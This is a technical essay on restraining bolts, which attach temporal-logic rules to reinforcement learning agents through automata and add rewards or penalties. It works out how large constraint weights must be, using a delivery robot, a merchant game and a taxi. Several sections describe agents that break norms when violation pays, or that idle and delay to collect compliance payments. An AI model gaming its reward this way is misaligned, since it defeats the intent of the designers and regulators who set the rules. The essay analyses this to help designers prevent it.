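# How large a constraint reward must be: weighting automaton-specified constraints against task reward

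## How a constraint becomes part of the reward

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the largest total of a numerical signal, the reward. The agent's designer chooses the reward to represent a job, such as points for each brick hit in a video game or each parcel delivered. Someone else, such as an owner or regulator, may want the agent to follow a rule while it does the job. A restraining bolt, named after the device that limits what droids can do in *Star Wars*, adds that rule from outside. It pairs a formal statement of the rule with a number that is added to the agent's reward when its behaviour fits the statement. The bolt doesn't limit the agent's actions directly. The agent still does whatever earns the largest total reward, so whether it follows the rule depends on how large the added number is relative to the rewards for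 the job.

### The agent's problem

Suppose a delivery robot must carry a parcel across a warehouse to a customer. It earns a reward of G when it delivers the parcel, which ends the episode (one run from start to finish). The robot must not enter a certain zone of the floor. One route goes around the zone and reaches the customer at step 10. A shortcut reaches the customer at step 6 but puts the robot inside the zone at step 3 only.

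Researchers model a problem like this as a Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP consists of a set of states (here, the places where the robot can be), a set of actions, a transition function and a reward function. The transition function gives the probability of each next state after the agent takes a given action in a given state, and the reward function assigns a number to each such move. "Markov" means that both functions depend only on the current move, not on earlier ones. A policy assigns an action to each state. In reinforcement learning, the agent knows which states and actions exist but has to learn the transition and reward functions by acting.

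Policies differ in when their rewards arrive as well as in how large they are. A discount factor γ, a number below 1, fixes how much the delay matters: a reward at step t counts for γ^(t−1) times its face value. The value of a policy ρ is the expected sum of its rewards after this shrinking:

v(ρ) = E[ R₁ + γ·R₂ + γ²·R₃ + … ]

An optimal policy is one with the highest value. If γ is 0.9, the route round the zone is worth 0.9⁹·G to the robot, or about 0.387·G, and the shortcut is worth 0.9⁵·G, or about 0.590·G. The shortcut is worth about 1.5 times as much because the robot earns the same fee four steps sooner. The robot therefore takes the shortcut if it has only its task reward, which is the reward it would receive without any constraint.

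### From a rule to an automaton

Many rules do not fit into the reward function of a plain MDP, because the reward depends on earlier events that may not show in the last state and action. *LTLf/LDLf Non-Markovian Rewards*, by Brafman, De Giacomo and Patrizi, gives the examples of always closing a door after opening it and bringing coffee only after a request. "Never enter the zone" raises the same difficulty if we want to know partway through a run whether the robot has kept the rule so far. At step 5, the robot on the shortcut is on ordinary floor, and its position does not show that it crossed the zone two steps earlier.

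The remedy begins with a language for rules about sequences. Linear temporal logic on finite traces, LTLf for short, starts from basic facts that are true or false at each step, such as "the robot is in the zone". It joins them with "and", "or" and "not", and adds operators for time: "next", "until", "eventually" and "always". A trace is the sequence of such facts over a run, and "finite" sets LTLf apart from the older logic LTL, whose formulas describe runs that never end. The robot's rule is the formula

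□¬zone (always, not in the zone)

and its negation, ◇zone, reads "eventually, in the zone". A richer relative, LDLf, also admits regular expressions over sequences. Restraining bolts work with either.

Every LTLf formula has an equivalent deterministic finite automaton (DFA). A DFA has finitely many states, including a starting state and some accepting states, and a table that gives the next state for each current state and reading. The equivalent DFA processes a run step by step and is in an accepting state exactly when the run so far satisfies the formula. For □¬zone, two states are enough, "kept" and "broken". The DFA starts in "kept", which is accepting, and stays there until a step inside the zone moves it to "broken", which is not accepting and which it can never leave. The DFA for ◇zone has the same states and transitions, but only "broken" is accepting.

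Brafman and colleagues add the automaton's state to the MDP. Each state of the resulting product MDP is a pair (q, s), where q is the automaton's state and s is the robot's. The robot moves from s to s′ with the same probability as before, and the automaton then moves from q to the one state q′ that its table prescribes. At step 5, a robot that took the shortcut is now in a different product state from a robot that reached the same spot legally. A reward that depended on history in the original MDP depends only on the current move in the product, so standard learning algorithms apply again.

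In the worst case, the automaton's size is doubly exponential in the length of the formula, but the automaton for a rule like the robot's is far smaller.

### The sum for compliance and the sum for violation

De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues (2019), in *Foundations for Restraining Bolts*, introduced the bolt as a set of pairs (φᵢ, rᵢ), each an LTLf or LDLf formula with a reward attached. Write R for the task reward. In the product MDP the agent then receives

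R′ = R(s, a, s′) + Σ rᵢ, summed over every i whose automaton lands in an accepting state at this step.

With the single formula □¬zone and a reward r, the robot receives r at every step until it first enters the zone, and from that step on it receives nothing more from the bolt. A designer who would rather give the reward once can use a special fact, Done, that becomes true when the episode ends. With the formula "Done eventually, and never in the zone", the robot receives the reward only at the end of the episode, if it has stayed out of the zone.

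De Giacomo and colleagues also wanted the bolt to work for agents that cannot perceive what the rule is about. In one of their examples, a robot serves drinks and snacks at a party under a rule against giving alcohol to minors. The bolt's sensors supply the guests' ages, which the robot never sees. From the bolt, the robot receives only the rewards and the automaton's current state, which is added to its own state. *Restraining bolts for Reinforcement Learning agents* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2020), a short version of the work, reduces the method to two steps, computing the automaton for each formula and then doing reinforcement learning on the product MDP with the summed reward.

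The variant that charges for violations came five years after the original. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, had found that payments for compliance can tempt an agent to drag out its run. Their normative restraining bolt therefore pairs each rule's violation formula, such as ◇zone, with a negative reward −rᵢ, where rᵢ is positive:

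R′ = R(s, a) − Σ rᵢ, summed over every i whose automaton reaches an accepting state at this step.

They took the idea from the logician Alan Ross Anderson, who held that failing to meet an obligation necessarily brings a sanction. Their automaton reads the agent's action as well as the state, because a norm may forbid an act, such as cutting wood at a tree, rather than a place.

With the minus sign alone, the bolt would penalize the robot at every step after it had been in the zone, however well it behaved, because "eventually, in the zone" stays true for the rest of the run. Neufeld and colleagues therefore reset the automaton to its starting state after each violation. (For duties to keep something up until a deadline, the automaton goes back to the state it was in just before the violation.) The reset also gives the agent a reason to avoid further violations. In their test game, a merchant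 who had to cross one dangerous area could still avoid a second one. Without the reset, they note, it would have entered the second area too, since it would have been punished either way.

Write C for the charge per violation. The two bolts then add the following amounts to the task reward on the robot's shortcut:

| Step | In the zone? | Task reward | Bolt paying r for "never in the zone" | Normative bolt charging C for each violation |
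|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | 0 | +r | 0 |
| 2 | no | 0 | +r | 0 |
| 3 | yes | 0 | 0 | −C |
| 4 | no | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | no | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | no | G | 0 | 0 |

When the robot goes round the zone, the bolt that rewards compliance adds r at each of the ten steps, and the normative bolt adds nothing. Both r and C are constraint weights. Every amount in the table is multiplied by γ^(t−1) before it is added to the robot's value.

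A year after their first paper, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, in *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, rewrote the charge in a form that is easier to reason with. (MORL is multi-objective reinforcement learning, in which an agent has several rewards at once.) They built the reset into the transitions of the product MDP and split each charge into a weight and a signal that is 1 at a violation and 0 otherwise. Expected values add up, so the value of any policy under one rule splits as well:

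v(ρ) = v_task(ρ) − C · D(ρ)

Here v_task is the value of the task reward alone, and D is the discounted violation count, the expected number of violations with each one multiplied by γ for each step before it. A compliant policy, one that never breaks the rule, has D = 0. The robot's shortcut has one violation at step 3, so its D is 0.9², or 0.81. The weight C appears only as the penalty for one undiscounted violation, and the rest of the expression depends on the environment and the policy.

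The papers differ slightly in timing, which can cause mistakes when a weight from one is reused in another. De Giacomo and colleagues' automaton reads the state the agent has just reached, whereas Neufeld and colleagues' reads the state the agent is acting from. The second version therefore penalizes the same visit to the zone one step later, which makes the discounted penalty 10% smaller at γ = 0.9. The delivery robot receives the penalty at step 3.

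### What the founders promised about size

De Giacomo and colleagues give little advice on how large the bolt's rewards should be. They write that choosing a suitable scaling factor for these rewards requires knowing only the order of magnitude of the agent's original rewards. A footnote adds that finding the right scaling factor is an important issue in reinforcement learning but outside the paper's scope. The short 2020 version omits the remark about the order of magnitude.

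Matching the constraint reward to the task reward's order of magnitude is a reasonable first guess, since a constraint reward of 1 will hardly restrain an agent whose task reward is 1,000. But the guess is loose because it ignores the discount factor, how early the violation comes, and how much longer the compliant route is, all of which affect the robot's value alongside G.

They are also cautious about obedience, saying that the agent learns to conform to the rule "as much as possible" and that they do not guarantee hard satisfaction of constraints even after training. A hard constraint is a rule that must hold however much task reward the agent loses by obeying it. They reason that a bolt's formula may be impossible to satisfy, since its author may write any formula over any features. That reason is sound but incomplete, because an agent may also break a rule it is able to follow. The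 delivery robot can go round the zone, but it won't if C is small enough. Elsewhere in the paper they write that, with enough training, the learned policy will in general satisfy the bolt's specifications. But training cannot make up for a weight that is too small, because more training only brings the agent closer to the optimum of the sum of rewards it has.

The paper's main theorem reduces learning under a bolt to ordinary reinforcement learning on the product MDP, so an agent that sees only its own state and the automaton's can learn an optimal policy for the summed reward. The theorem holds for every choice of the constraint rewards rᵢ, including zero. If r is zero, the robot can still provably learn the optimal policy, but that policy is the shortcut through the zone. To conclude that the robot will keep the rule, one must also show that the policy with the highest summed reward complies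 with it, which depends on the size of r.

The proof may need an assumption that it doesn't state. It has to show that, given the automaton's state and the agent's state, the features hidden from the agent don't affect the value of an optimal policy. De Giacomo and colleagues argue that the next automaton state follows from the present one and the next hidden features, so the present hidden features can be ignored. But in their set-up the next hidden features may depend on the present ones. If different guests sat at the party's tables every evening, the value of offering somebody a beer would depend on that person's age, which neither the robot nor the automaton had recorded. This problem doesn't arise in the forbidden-zone case, because the robot's position determines whether it is in the zone.

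The experiments in the 2019 paper are not a demanding test of the size of r either. In the video game Breakout, the bolt asks for the columns of bricks to be removed from left to right, and an agent that obeys still hits every brick and earns every point. At most, the rule slows the agent down, and a delay barely reduces the return at the γ of 0.999 that the researchers used. At that discount factor, the delivery robot's two routes would be worth about 0.991·G and 0.995·G. The training procedure also ends an episode as soon as the automaton reaches a state from which no formula can be satisfied. An agent that breaks the rule irreparably therefore loses all later task reward, whatever the size of r. If the robot were trained this way and took the shortcut, its episode would end at step 3, before it could make the delivery and earn G. The results are good evidence that agents can learn rules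 about sequences from an automaton's state, but weak evidence that a constraint reward of roughly the right order of magnitude will outweigh the gain from a tempting violation.

To check formally that an optimal policy complies, De Giacomo and colleagues recommend modelling how the agent's actions affect the features in the rule, then running a model checker, a program that examines every possible course of the model for violations. This tests a weight that has already been chosen. Neufeld and colleagues (2024) report that they chose their penalties by trial and error, and say that De Giacomo and colleagues did the same. *Built to Behave* (Tulcan, 2026), a thesis on the whole family of bolts, still lists trial and error as the normative bolt's weakness and presents an extension that computes the penalties instead.

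## When breaking the rule earns more than keeping it

Suppose the delivery robot has finished training with a penalty C in its reward and still cuts through the zone. It may have learned badly, or the shortcut may have the highest value under the summed reward, in which case the robot has learned perfectly and C is too small. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026), in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, treat this as ordinary behaviour for reinforcement learning agents, which put high reward above everything else and so often learn to violate human norms.

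To find out when violation pays, compare one violating policy, ρ_v, with the best compliant policy, ρ_c. The charge takes nothing from the compliant policy, so the violating one is worth more when

v_task(ρ_v) − C · D(ρ_v) > v_task(ρ_c)

The two are worth the same at

C* = [ v_task(ρ_v) − v_task(ρ_c) ] / D(ρ_v)

The break-even weight C* is the task value gained by violating the constraint, divided by the discounted violation count. At C*, the violating and compliant policies have equal return and a learner may settle on either, so the penalty weight has to exceed C*.

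Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, gives the hypothetical example of a self-driving taxi that has to pick up a customer waiting by the road. Stopping on the road earns a reward of 100 but breaks a parking rule, while driving to a nearby car park at the legal speed earns 60. With one violation and no discounting, the break-even weight for the parking rule is 40. Speeding to the car park earns 80, so the break-even weight for the speed limit is 20. A weight of 30 on both rules would therefore stop the speeding, but the illegal stop would still be the taxi's best option.

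### The price of a shortcut

With the robot's two routes worth γ⁵·G and γ⁹·G in task reward, and D equal to γ² on the shortcut, the break-even weight is

C* = (γ⁵ − γ⁹)·G / γ² = (γ³ − γ⁷)·G

which at γ = 0.9 comes to about 0.25·G. With a fee of 10, the robot keeps out of the zone if the charge is more than 2.51. A designer who picks C = 5 has a margin of about two to one. If the fee then rises to 20, the break-even weight rises to 5.01 and the same charge fails:

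| Fee G | Charge C | Value of the shortcut | Value of the route round the zone | Optimal policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 5.90 − 4.05 = 1.85 | 3.87 | keeps the rule |
| 20 | 5 | 11.81 − 4.05 = 7.76 | 7.75 | breaks the rule |

The bolt is unchanged in the second row. The threshold grows in proportion to the task reward, so a fixed weight can become too small when someone raises G. This is a practical problem when one party attaches the bolt to another party's agent, because the regulator sets C but the operator can double the fee without considering the zone.

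The fee may also differ from parcel to parcel. If the robot can see the fee before it sets out, its optimal policy at C = 5 is to go round the zone when the fee is below about 19.94 and cut through it when the fee is higher. An inspector who watched a week of ordinary, low-fee deliveries would therefore see perfect compliance.

The threshold can also change when G stays the same. Designers often give an agent a small penalty for every step so that it finishes sooner. A step penalty of 1 penalizes the four extra steps of the longer route, which raises the break-even weight by about 2.26, from 2.51 to 4.76 at G = 10. A constraint penalty of 5 still works, but most of its margin is gone.

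Alcaraz concludes that if the task reward has no upper limit, no penalty can guarantee that the agent won't find some reward high enough to justify a violation. The argument doesn't apply if there is a largest possible gain. By contrast, a proposition in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) states that, in the paper's setting, some finite weight makes every optimal policy compliant as long as a compliant policy exists.

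### Telling a low charge from a failure to learn

The break-even weight gives a test for an agent that misbehaves after training, which is to compare its average summed reward with that of a handwritten compliant policy. If the handwritten policy earns more, training failed to find a better policy. If it earns less, the penalty may be too low, although a better compliant policy might still beat the agent. For the robot at G = 20 and C = 5, the shortcut would earn only about 0.01 more than the compliant route, so two training runs could easily end with different routes.

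The experiments in *NormGym* (2026) look like the other kind of failure. The agents use a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the value of each action, and must infer an unstated norm from public signals of disapproval. They earn 10 for each advance towards the goal and lose 20 for each violation. Without penalties, agents with two different network designs completed 100.0% and 98.3% of the tasks on a layout they had trained on, but completed the task while keeping the norm only 6.7% and 8.7% of the time. With penalties, task completion fell to 10.7% and 16.0%, and the rate of completing the task while keeping the norm rose only to 8.0% and 12.7%.

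The agents stopped finishing the tasks, even though finishing them within the norm would have earned far more. If the norm penalty had simply been too small, they would have kept finishing the tasks and being penalized for their violations. Raising the norm penalty above 20 would probably make the problem worse. However, the comparison also removes a separate penalty of 5 for collisions, so it can't isolate the effect of the norm penalty. An agent that can't infer the norm from what it sees may have no compliant policy available, in which case giving up on the task could be close to the best it can do.

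### Gains that outlast the violation

The robot's shortcut pays once. Other violations go on paying. Suppose a faster motor lies inside the zone, and a robot that has fetched it earns an extra Δ at every later step of a run that never ends. If it enters the zone at step k, the extra rewards begin at step k+1 and add up to

γᵏ·Δ·(1 + γ + γ² + …) = γᵏ·Δ / (1 − γ)

The robot pays the charge once, at step k, where it counts for γ^(k−1)·C. Dividing by γ^(k−1) gives the break-even weight

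C* = γ·Δ / (1 − γ)

At γ = 0.9 this is 9Δ. It rises to 99Δ at γ = 0.99 and to 999Δ at γ = 0.999, which De Giacomo and colleagues used to train their agents. A designer who looked at the rewards step by step would see an extra 1 at some steps and might think a penalty of 10 was more than enough.

The discount factor pushes the two kinds of gain in opposite directions:

| γ | Delivery four steps sooner, G = 10 | Extra reward of 1 at each of the next 100 steps | Extra reward of 1 at every later step, without end |
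|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.51 | 9.0 | 9 |
| 0.99 | 0.38 | 62.8 | 99 |
| 0.999 | 0.04 | 95.1 | 999 |

An agent that hardly discounts gains little from getting a reward sooner, so the penalty needed to keep it out of the zone shrinks almost to zero. But a lasting advantage is worth a lot to that agent. The third column shows that the length of the run also matters when γ is high. At γ = 0.9, the agent gives almost no weight to rewards after the first few dozen steps, so a hundred-step run is practically equivalent to an endless one.

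The wording of the rule can reduce how large the penalty must be. If the rule forbids driving with the motor, and the bolt penalizes the robot for every step on which it does so, the penalty recurs along with the gain, so it only has to exceed Δ.

Neufeld and colleagues published a calculation of the same kind in their 2024 paper. A merchant earns 50 for extracting a resource and another 100 for unloading it at the market, and a rule forbids taking wood from trees. In their sum, one felling costs the merchant one payment of r for compliance, so r works exactly as a charge would. Compared with a merchant who takes only ore, the one who also takes the wood gains 50 at the tree and 100 six steps later. The rule therefore holds only if

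r > 50 + 100·γ⁶

or about 103.14 at γ = 0.9. More than half of that comes from the later sale. A designer who looked only at what the merchant earns at the tree would choose something a little over 50, and the merchant would go on cutting wood.

In these cases the violation comes before the gain. When the gain comes first, discounting shrinks the penalty relative to it. Suppose the robot skips a recharge, gains 1 immediately, and stalls inside the zone 20 steps later. The penalty must exceed 1/γ²⁰, or about 8.2 at γ = 0.9, to outweigh the gain. If the robot stalls 50 steps later, the penalty must exceed about 194. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) accounts for this delay in its analysis of how large a penalty must be, by assuming that a wrong action leads to an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps.

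Alcaraz recommends not discounting violations in problems that are sure to end, so that a distant but inevitable violation keeps its full weight. He can do that because his agent estimates violations and task reward separately, whereas a bolt that adds everything into one reward has a single γ for both.

### Violations that happen only sometimes

Now let the shortcut run along the edge of the zone instead of through it. The robot still delivers at step 6, and with probability p it slips inside at step 3. The gain is the same as before, but the discounted violation count falls to 0.81·p, so the break-even weight becomes

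C* = (γ³ − γ⁷)·G / p

At G = 10 and γ = 0.9, a violation that happens one time in ten needs a charge of more than 25. One that happens one time in a hundred needs about 251, and one time in a thousand about 2,507. The robot collects its early fee on every run but incurs the charge on very few, so each charge must also make up for the runs without one. The same division applies if the robot enters the zone every time but the bolt's sensors detect only a fraction p of the entries.

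The penalty is hardest to set for rare violations, partly because an error in p directly changes the penalty required. If the designer believes p is 0.01 and the true value is 0.002, the penalty should have been about 1,250 instead of 251. Estimating p from experience is also slow. Even when p is 0.01, a hundred runs along the edge will show no slips about 37% of the time, and the risky route will then look compliant to the designer.

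The agent has the same difficulty. With a charge of 502, twice the break-even weight at p = 0.01, the shortcut is worse than the long route by about 2 points per run on average. But the charge applies in only one run in a hundred, as a loss of about 406 after discounting, so the total has a standard deviation of about 40. The agent would need roughly 400 runs to reduce the random error in its average to the size of the difference it has to detect. If the violation were certain to happen, the charge would not add this noise.

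Dividing by p is right only when the agent gets the gain whether or not the violation happens. *ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example where the gain depends on the violation. The agent starts one step from an unsafe state and two steps from its goal. Reaching either one ends the run, and each step gives a reward of −1 with no discounting. If entering the unsafe state also gives −1, the best policy is to enter it, for a total reward of −1 instead of −2 for reaching the goal. The penalty for entering the unsafe state has to be larger than 2 for the goal to be the better choice.

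They then make the moves unreliable. The first action has the opposite effect with probability p, and the last step to the goal can fail and leave the agent where it was. If that step also fails with probability p, and p is below one half, the threshold is 1 + 1/(1 − p). At p = 0.25 that is 2.33, only slightly above the value of 2 at p = 0. The agent avoids the longer walk only on runs that end in the unsafe state, so gain and violation become rarer together and their ratio hardly changes.

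Nangue Tasse and colleagues' general formula has to cover harder cases. It divides by what they call controllability, the smallest difference that a change of policy can make to the probability of ending safely. This difference matters more than the risk itself when even the most careful route carries some danger. Moving the robot from a 3% risk of slipping to a 2% risk requires the same penalty as moving it from 1% to zero, provided that the careful route is equally slow in both cases and any slip comes at step 3.

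They also tested the effect of chance in a grid with a pool of lava, where a random action sometimes replaced the agent's own. Their algorithm chose larger penalties as these slips became more frequent. This is only weak evidence that frequent slips require larger penalties, because the algorithm sets the penalty from the spread of the agent's own value estimates, and nobody measured the smallest penalty that would have worked. They tested penalty size more directly in a separate run with fixed penalties between 0 and 5. Small penalties left the agent with unsafe policies, and large ones slowed its learning.

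### What a designer has to know

For a violation at step k with probability p, the break-even weight has the general form

C* = (1/p) · Σ γ^(t−k)·gₜ, summed over every step t

where gₜ is the extra task reward that the violating policy expects at step t, compared with the best compliant one. To set a weight, then, a designer has to know how large the gain is, how long it lasts, how likely the violation is, and when it comes relative to the gain. The designer also needs to know how well the agent could do within the rule, since the gain is measured from there. If someone finds a faster legal route through the warehouse, the break-even weight falls.

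None of this appears in the rule, and little of it appears in the reward function. The robot's fee was 10 in several of the examples above, yet the break-even weight ranged from 0.04 to 2,507 depending on γ and p. The task reward has a weight of 1 in the sum, but a constraint weight larger than 1 may still be far too small. Neufeld and colleagues warn in their 2025 paper that an agent with such a weight "likely won't" put the norm before its task.

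Their case studies show how much the weight for one rule can vary within one game. In both, the merchant must keep out of dangerous areas. In the first, where the merchant must also reach the market before sunset, the computed weight for avoiding danger is 57.5. In the second, it is 2.9. There the game pushes the merchant towards the market, and another norm, with a weight of 67.7, requires it to give up its goods if bandits attack. This norm probably explains much of the gap, because a merchant who enters a dangerous area now loses either its goods or a further 67.7, so the penalty for entering can be small.

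## Paying for compliance or charging for violation

A charge for each violation is only one way to put a rule into the reward, and the delivery robot's break-even weight of 0.25·G holds for that way alone. The bolt can instead pay r at every step while the rule holds, or pay r once, at the end of a run that never broke it. It can also charge C and end the episode at the moment of the violation. The weight that makes the robot deliver its parcel without entering the zone is very different in each case:

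| What the bolt does | Weight needed at γ = 0.9 | Weight needed at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Pays r at every step while the rule holds | between 0.044·G and 0.111·G | between 0.0049·G and 0.0101·G |
| Pays r at the end of a run without violations | above 0.524·G | above 0.041·G |
| Charges C for each violation | above 0.251·G | above 0.038·G |
| Charges C and ends the episode | any C, even 0 | any C, even 0 |

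The reward for each legal step has an upper limit as well as a lower one, because if it is too large, the robot gets the most total reward by never delivering.

### A payment is a charge plus a bonus for time

Let b be 1 at a step where the automaton is in "broken" and 0 where it is in "kept". A bolt that pays r while the rule holds then adds r·(1 − b) at each step, which equals r − r·b. In other words, it pays r unconditionally and takes r back at every step after the violation. Over a run of T steps, the value of a policy is

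v(ρ) = v_task(ρ) + r·(1 + γ + … + γ^(T−1)) − r·B(ρ)

where B is the discounted number of steps spent in "broken". The middle term depends only on how long the run lasts. If all runs have the same length, or if no run ever ends, that term is the same for every policy and cannot affect which one is best. The payment then works exactly like a charge of r at every step from the violation onwards.

In an endless task this is a great convenience. Take the robot that can fetch a faster motor from the zone and earn an extra Δ at every later step. Counted from the step on which it enters, it gains γΔ/(1−γ) and forfeits payments worth r/(1−γ). The factor 1/(1−γ) cancels, so the rule holds if

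r > γΔ

and r never has to exceed Δ, whatever the discount factor. A single charge, by contrast, has to grow with 1/(1−γ). The payment is no gentler, since the forfeited sums add up to the same total, but that total grows with the agent's horizon without anyone having to recalculate it.

The drawback is that the robot can lose its compliance rewards only once, so if it slides into the zone by accident at step 5, it may as well use the zone for the rest of the run.

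### Why the bonus invites delay

The delivery robot ends its own run by delivering the parcel, so it controls T. After discounting, the legal route's ten payments are worth 6.51·r and the shortcut's two are worth 1.9·r. The difference of 4.61·r must outweigh the 0.203·G that the shortcut gains by being faster, so r must exceed 0.044·G. About 1.83·r of that difference is a bonus for a run that lasts four steps longer, which supports the rule here because the legal route is the slower one.

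But the robot could take longer still, by idling on ordinary floor. If it stays out of the zone and delivers at step T, its value is

γ^(T−1)·G + r·(1 − γ^T)/(1−γ) = r/(1−γ) + γ^T·[ G/γ − r/(1−γ) ]

The bracket does not contain T, so the robot should deliver as early as it can if the bracket is positive and as late as it can if the bracket is negative. In the negative case, it should never deliver if the run has no time limit. The sign changes at r = (1−γ)·G/γ, which is G/9 at γ = 0.9.

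With a compliance reward of 0.8 per step, the robot therefore behaves as intended only if the task reward for the bolt is between 7.2 and 18.2. Above that range the robot cuts through the zone, and below it the robot idles. A log of violations would not reveal the idling, because an idle robot breaks no rule. A designer who can also change the task reward can subtract the compliance reward r at every step, which leaves only a penalty for violations.

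### The merchant example

In 2024, Neufeld and colleagues argued against rewarding compliance by comparing three policies in a small version of their merchant game. The merchant starts in an area where bandits attack, and a rock and a tree lie on its way to the market. The rewards (50 for extracting, 100 for unloading) and the ban on wood are as before, and the bolt gives a reward of r at every step while the formula "always, if at a tree, do not extract" holds.

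- The merchant fights its way out, takes the ore and sells it. This is worth 50γ² + 100γ¹⁰ + r·(1 + γ + … + γ⁹).
- The merchant also cuts and sells the wood. In their sum this is worth 50γ² + 50γ⁴ + 200γ¹⁰ + r·(1 + γ + … + γ⁹) − r·γ⁴.
- The merchant stays among the bandits and keeps trying to escape, which always fails in this game, until it reaches its damage limit after 15 attempts and loses 50. This is worth r·(1 + γ + … + γ¹⁴) − 50γ¹⁵.

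Obeying is better than cutting wood above the limit already worked out, 50 + 100γ⁶, or 103.14 at γ = 0.9. Obeying is better than staying put if

r < (50 + 100γ⁸ + 50γ¹³) / (γ⁸·(1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + γ⁴))

which is 59.99. No payment meets both conditions. Ciabattoni and Neufeld restate the result for a wider audience in AIhub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025), where they write that in some scenarios the agent will ignore the norms or procrastinate "no matter which rewards we choose". In 2026 Neufeld and colleagues raised the same objection to another group's method, which trains a neural network by rewarding compliance.

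The sum for the second policy contains a mistake. It deducts the constraint reward only for the step on which the merchant cuts the wood, r·γ⁴, and resumes the reward at the next step. But "always, if at a tree, do not extract" is false of any run that contains a felling, so the formula's automaton can never leave its violated state. *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni) likewise treats a path with one violating state as non-compliant for formulas of this form.

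The merchant who cuts wood therefore loses every payment from that step on, r·(γ⁴ + … + γ⁹) in all. The lower limit becomes

r > (50 + 100γ⁶) / (1 + γ + … + γ⁵) = 103.14 / 4.69 ≈ 22.0

and any payment between 22.0 and 59.99 makes obeying the best of the three policies. At r = 40 the values are:

| Policy | Value if a felling costs one payment | Value if it costs all later payments |
|---|---|---|
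| Obeys and sells the ore | 335.9 | 335.9 |
| Also cuts and sells the wood | 377.3 | 280.6 |
| Stays among the bandits | 307.3 | 307.3 |

The 2024 paper describes a way to reset automata, but only for the violation and exception formulas of its own bolt. This reset returns an automaton to its start when it enters an accepting state, and the merchant is stuck in a state that is not accepting. A designer could add a different reset that returns the payment bolt to "kept" after each felling. The original sums would then be right, and no payment would work. A designer might still want this reset, because without it the merchant can cut down a second tree without losing any more reward.

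Without the reset, the three policies do not prove the claim. But the merchant has another option, which the comparison leaves out. It can make some failed attempts to escape, then fight, and carry on as an obedient merchant. Nothing in the description of the game rules this out, and the sums charge nothing for damage below the limit. By the same algebra as for the idling robot, waiting pays once

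r > (1−γ)·(50/γ⁸ + 100)

which is about 21.6 at γ = 0.9, just under the 22.0 that it takes to protect the trees. So every payment large enough to stop the felling also makes the merchant waste 14 turns before it sets off. At r = 40 this policy is worth 385.3, more than anything in the table. Staying until the damage limit is never the best choice, since a merchant who fights at the last moment collects more payments and sells its ore as well.

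The 2024 conclusion holds in a milder form, in which the merchant obeys and finishes its job, but late. At γ = 0.9 the margin is only 0.4, and it depends heavily on the discount factor. At γ = 0.8, the merchant obeys without waiting for payments between 20.7 and 79.6. At γ = 0.99, the merchant gains by waiting once the payment reaches 1.5, but stops felling trees only at 24.6. Agents with long horizons are common, so the warning against payments at every step is sound, even though the published arithmetic doesn't establish it. Neufeld and colleagues also report that agents in their experiments prolonged their runs and got stuck in cycles, but give no figures.

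Charging more than 103.14 for each felling protects the trees without giving the merchant a reason to wait. Charges do not prevent every kind of stalling, though. In the full game, the only road to the market crosses a dangerous area. Neufeld and colleagues found in 2025 that when the sole norm was to avoid such areas, the merchant circled near its home until the episode timed out. This merchant had no legal way to do its job, whereas the merchant that received payments had a legal way but delayed using it.

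### Paying once, at the end

The founders' payment at the end of the episode rewards compliance without rewarding time. The robot receives r together with its fee, and idling postpones both. The legal route is better if γ⁹·(G + r) > γ⁵·G, so

r > (1/γ⁴ − 1)·G

or about 0.524·G at γ = 0.9. That is twice the charge needed for a violation, because the payment comes at step 10, where it counts for 0.387 of its face value, and the charge comes at step 3, where it counts for 0.81.

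The merchant example has a solution of this kind, which the 2024 paper does not consider. If the merchant receives a reward r for unloading without having cut any wood, it obeys whenever r > 50/γ⁶ + 100, or about 194.1. Increasing r further does not make the merchant wait, because waiting shrinks this reward too.

On long runs, discounting means that a reward for compliance given at the end must be very large. Suppose a violation earns 10 at the first step of a 100-step run, with γ = 0.9. An immediate penalty of just over 10 prevents it, but a reward at the end would have to be about 339,000. In a task that never ends, the restraining bolt would never give that reward.

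Giving the reward r at the end of the episode can also encourage the robot to stop early. If the robot could return to its dock and end the episode at the first step, it would collect r immediately for obeying the constraint, without making a delivery. This gives a higher return than delivering by the legal route when r exceeds 0.632·G, so r would have to lie between 0.524·G and 0.632·G. The designer can remove the upper limit by writing the delivery into the formula, so that the bolt gives r only if the robot also delivers.

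De Giacomo and colleagues use reward shaping to deal with the long wait for the constraint reward, giving the agent part of it early as the automaton moves closer to satisfaction. They omit the details for lack of space, but shaping in its standard form speeds up learning without changing which policy is best, so it would not lower the r that the designer needs. Their training procedure also ends an episode as soon as the automaton reaches a state where the formula is satisfied, which stops the agent from collecting the constraint reward repeatedly. This suits a rule that requires an achievement, such as clearing columns of bricks in order, but not "never in the zone", which is satisfied from the first step.

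### Charging for the same rule again

The normative bolt's reset also determines how many penalties one violation brings. In the 2025 version by Neufeld and colleagues, the agent receives the penalty on the transition that would take the automaton into an accepting state. The automaton instead moves to a different state, which depends on the kind of duty.

After a violation of a simple prohibition, the automaton returns to its start state, so the robot can be penalized again at the next step. If the robot's shortcut crossed a wider zone and kept it inside for steps 3, 4 and 5, it would be penalized three times. Its discounted violation count would rise from 0.81 to 2.20, and the break-even weight at G = 10 would fall from 2.51 to 0.93. The penalty therefore applies to each step in the zone, and a designer who intends a fixed penalty per visit will penalize long visits too heavily.

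The automaton for a duty with a deadline also returns to its start state. Suppose the robot is called to a loading dock and must get there before a bell rings. If it misses the bell, it incurs the penalty C once and the duty lapses until the next call, so it has no reason to arrive late rather than not at all. Encouraging late arrival takes a second rule, which logicians call a contrary-to-duty obligation, with its own penalty that applies only after the first rule is violated.

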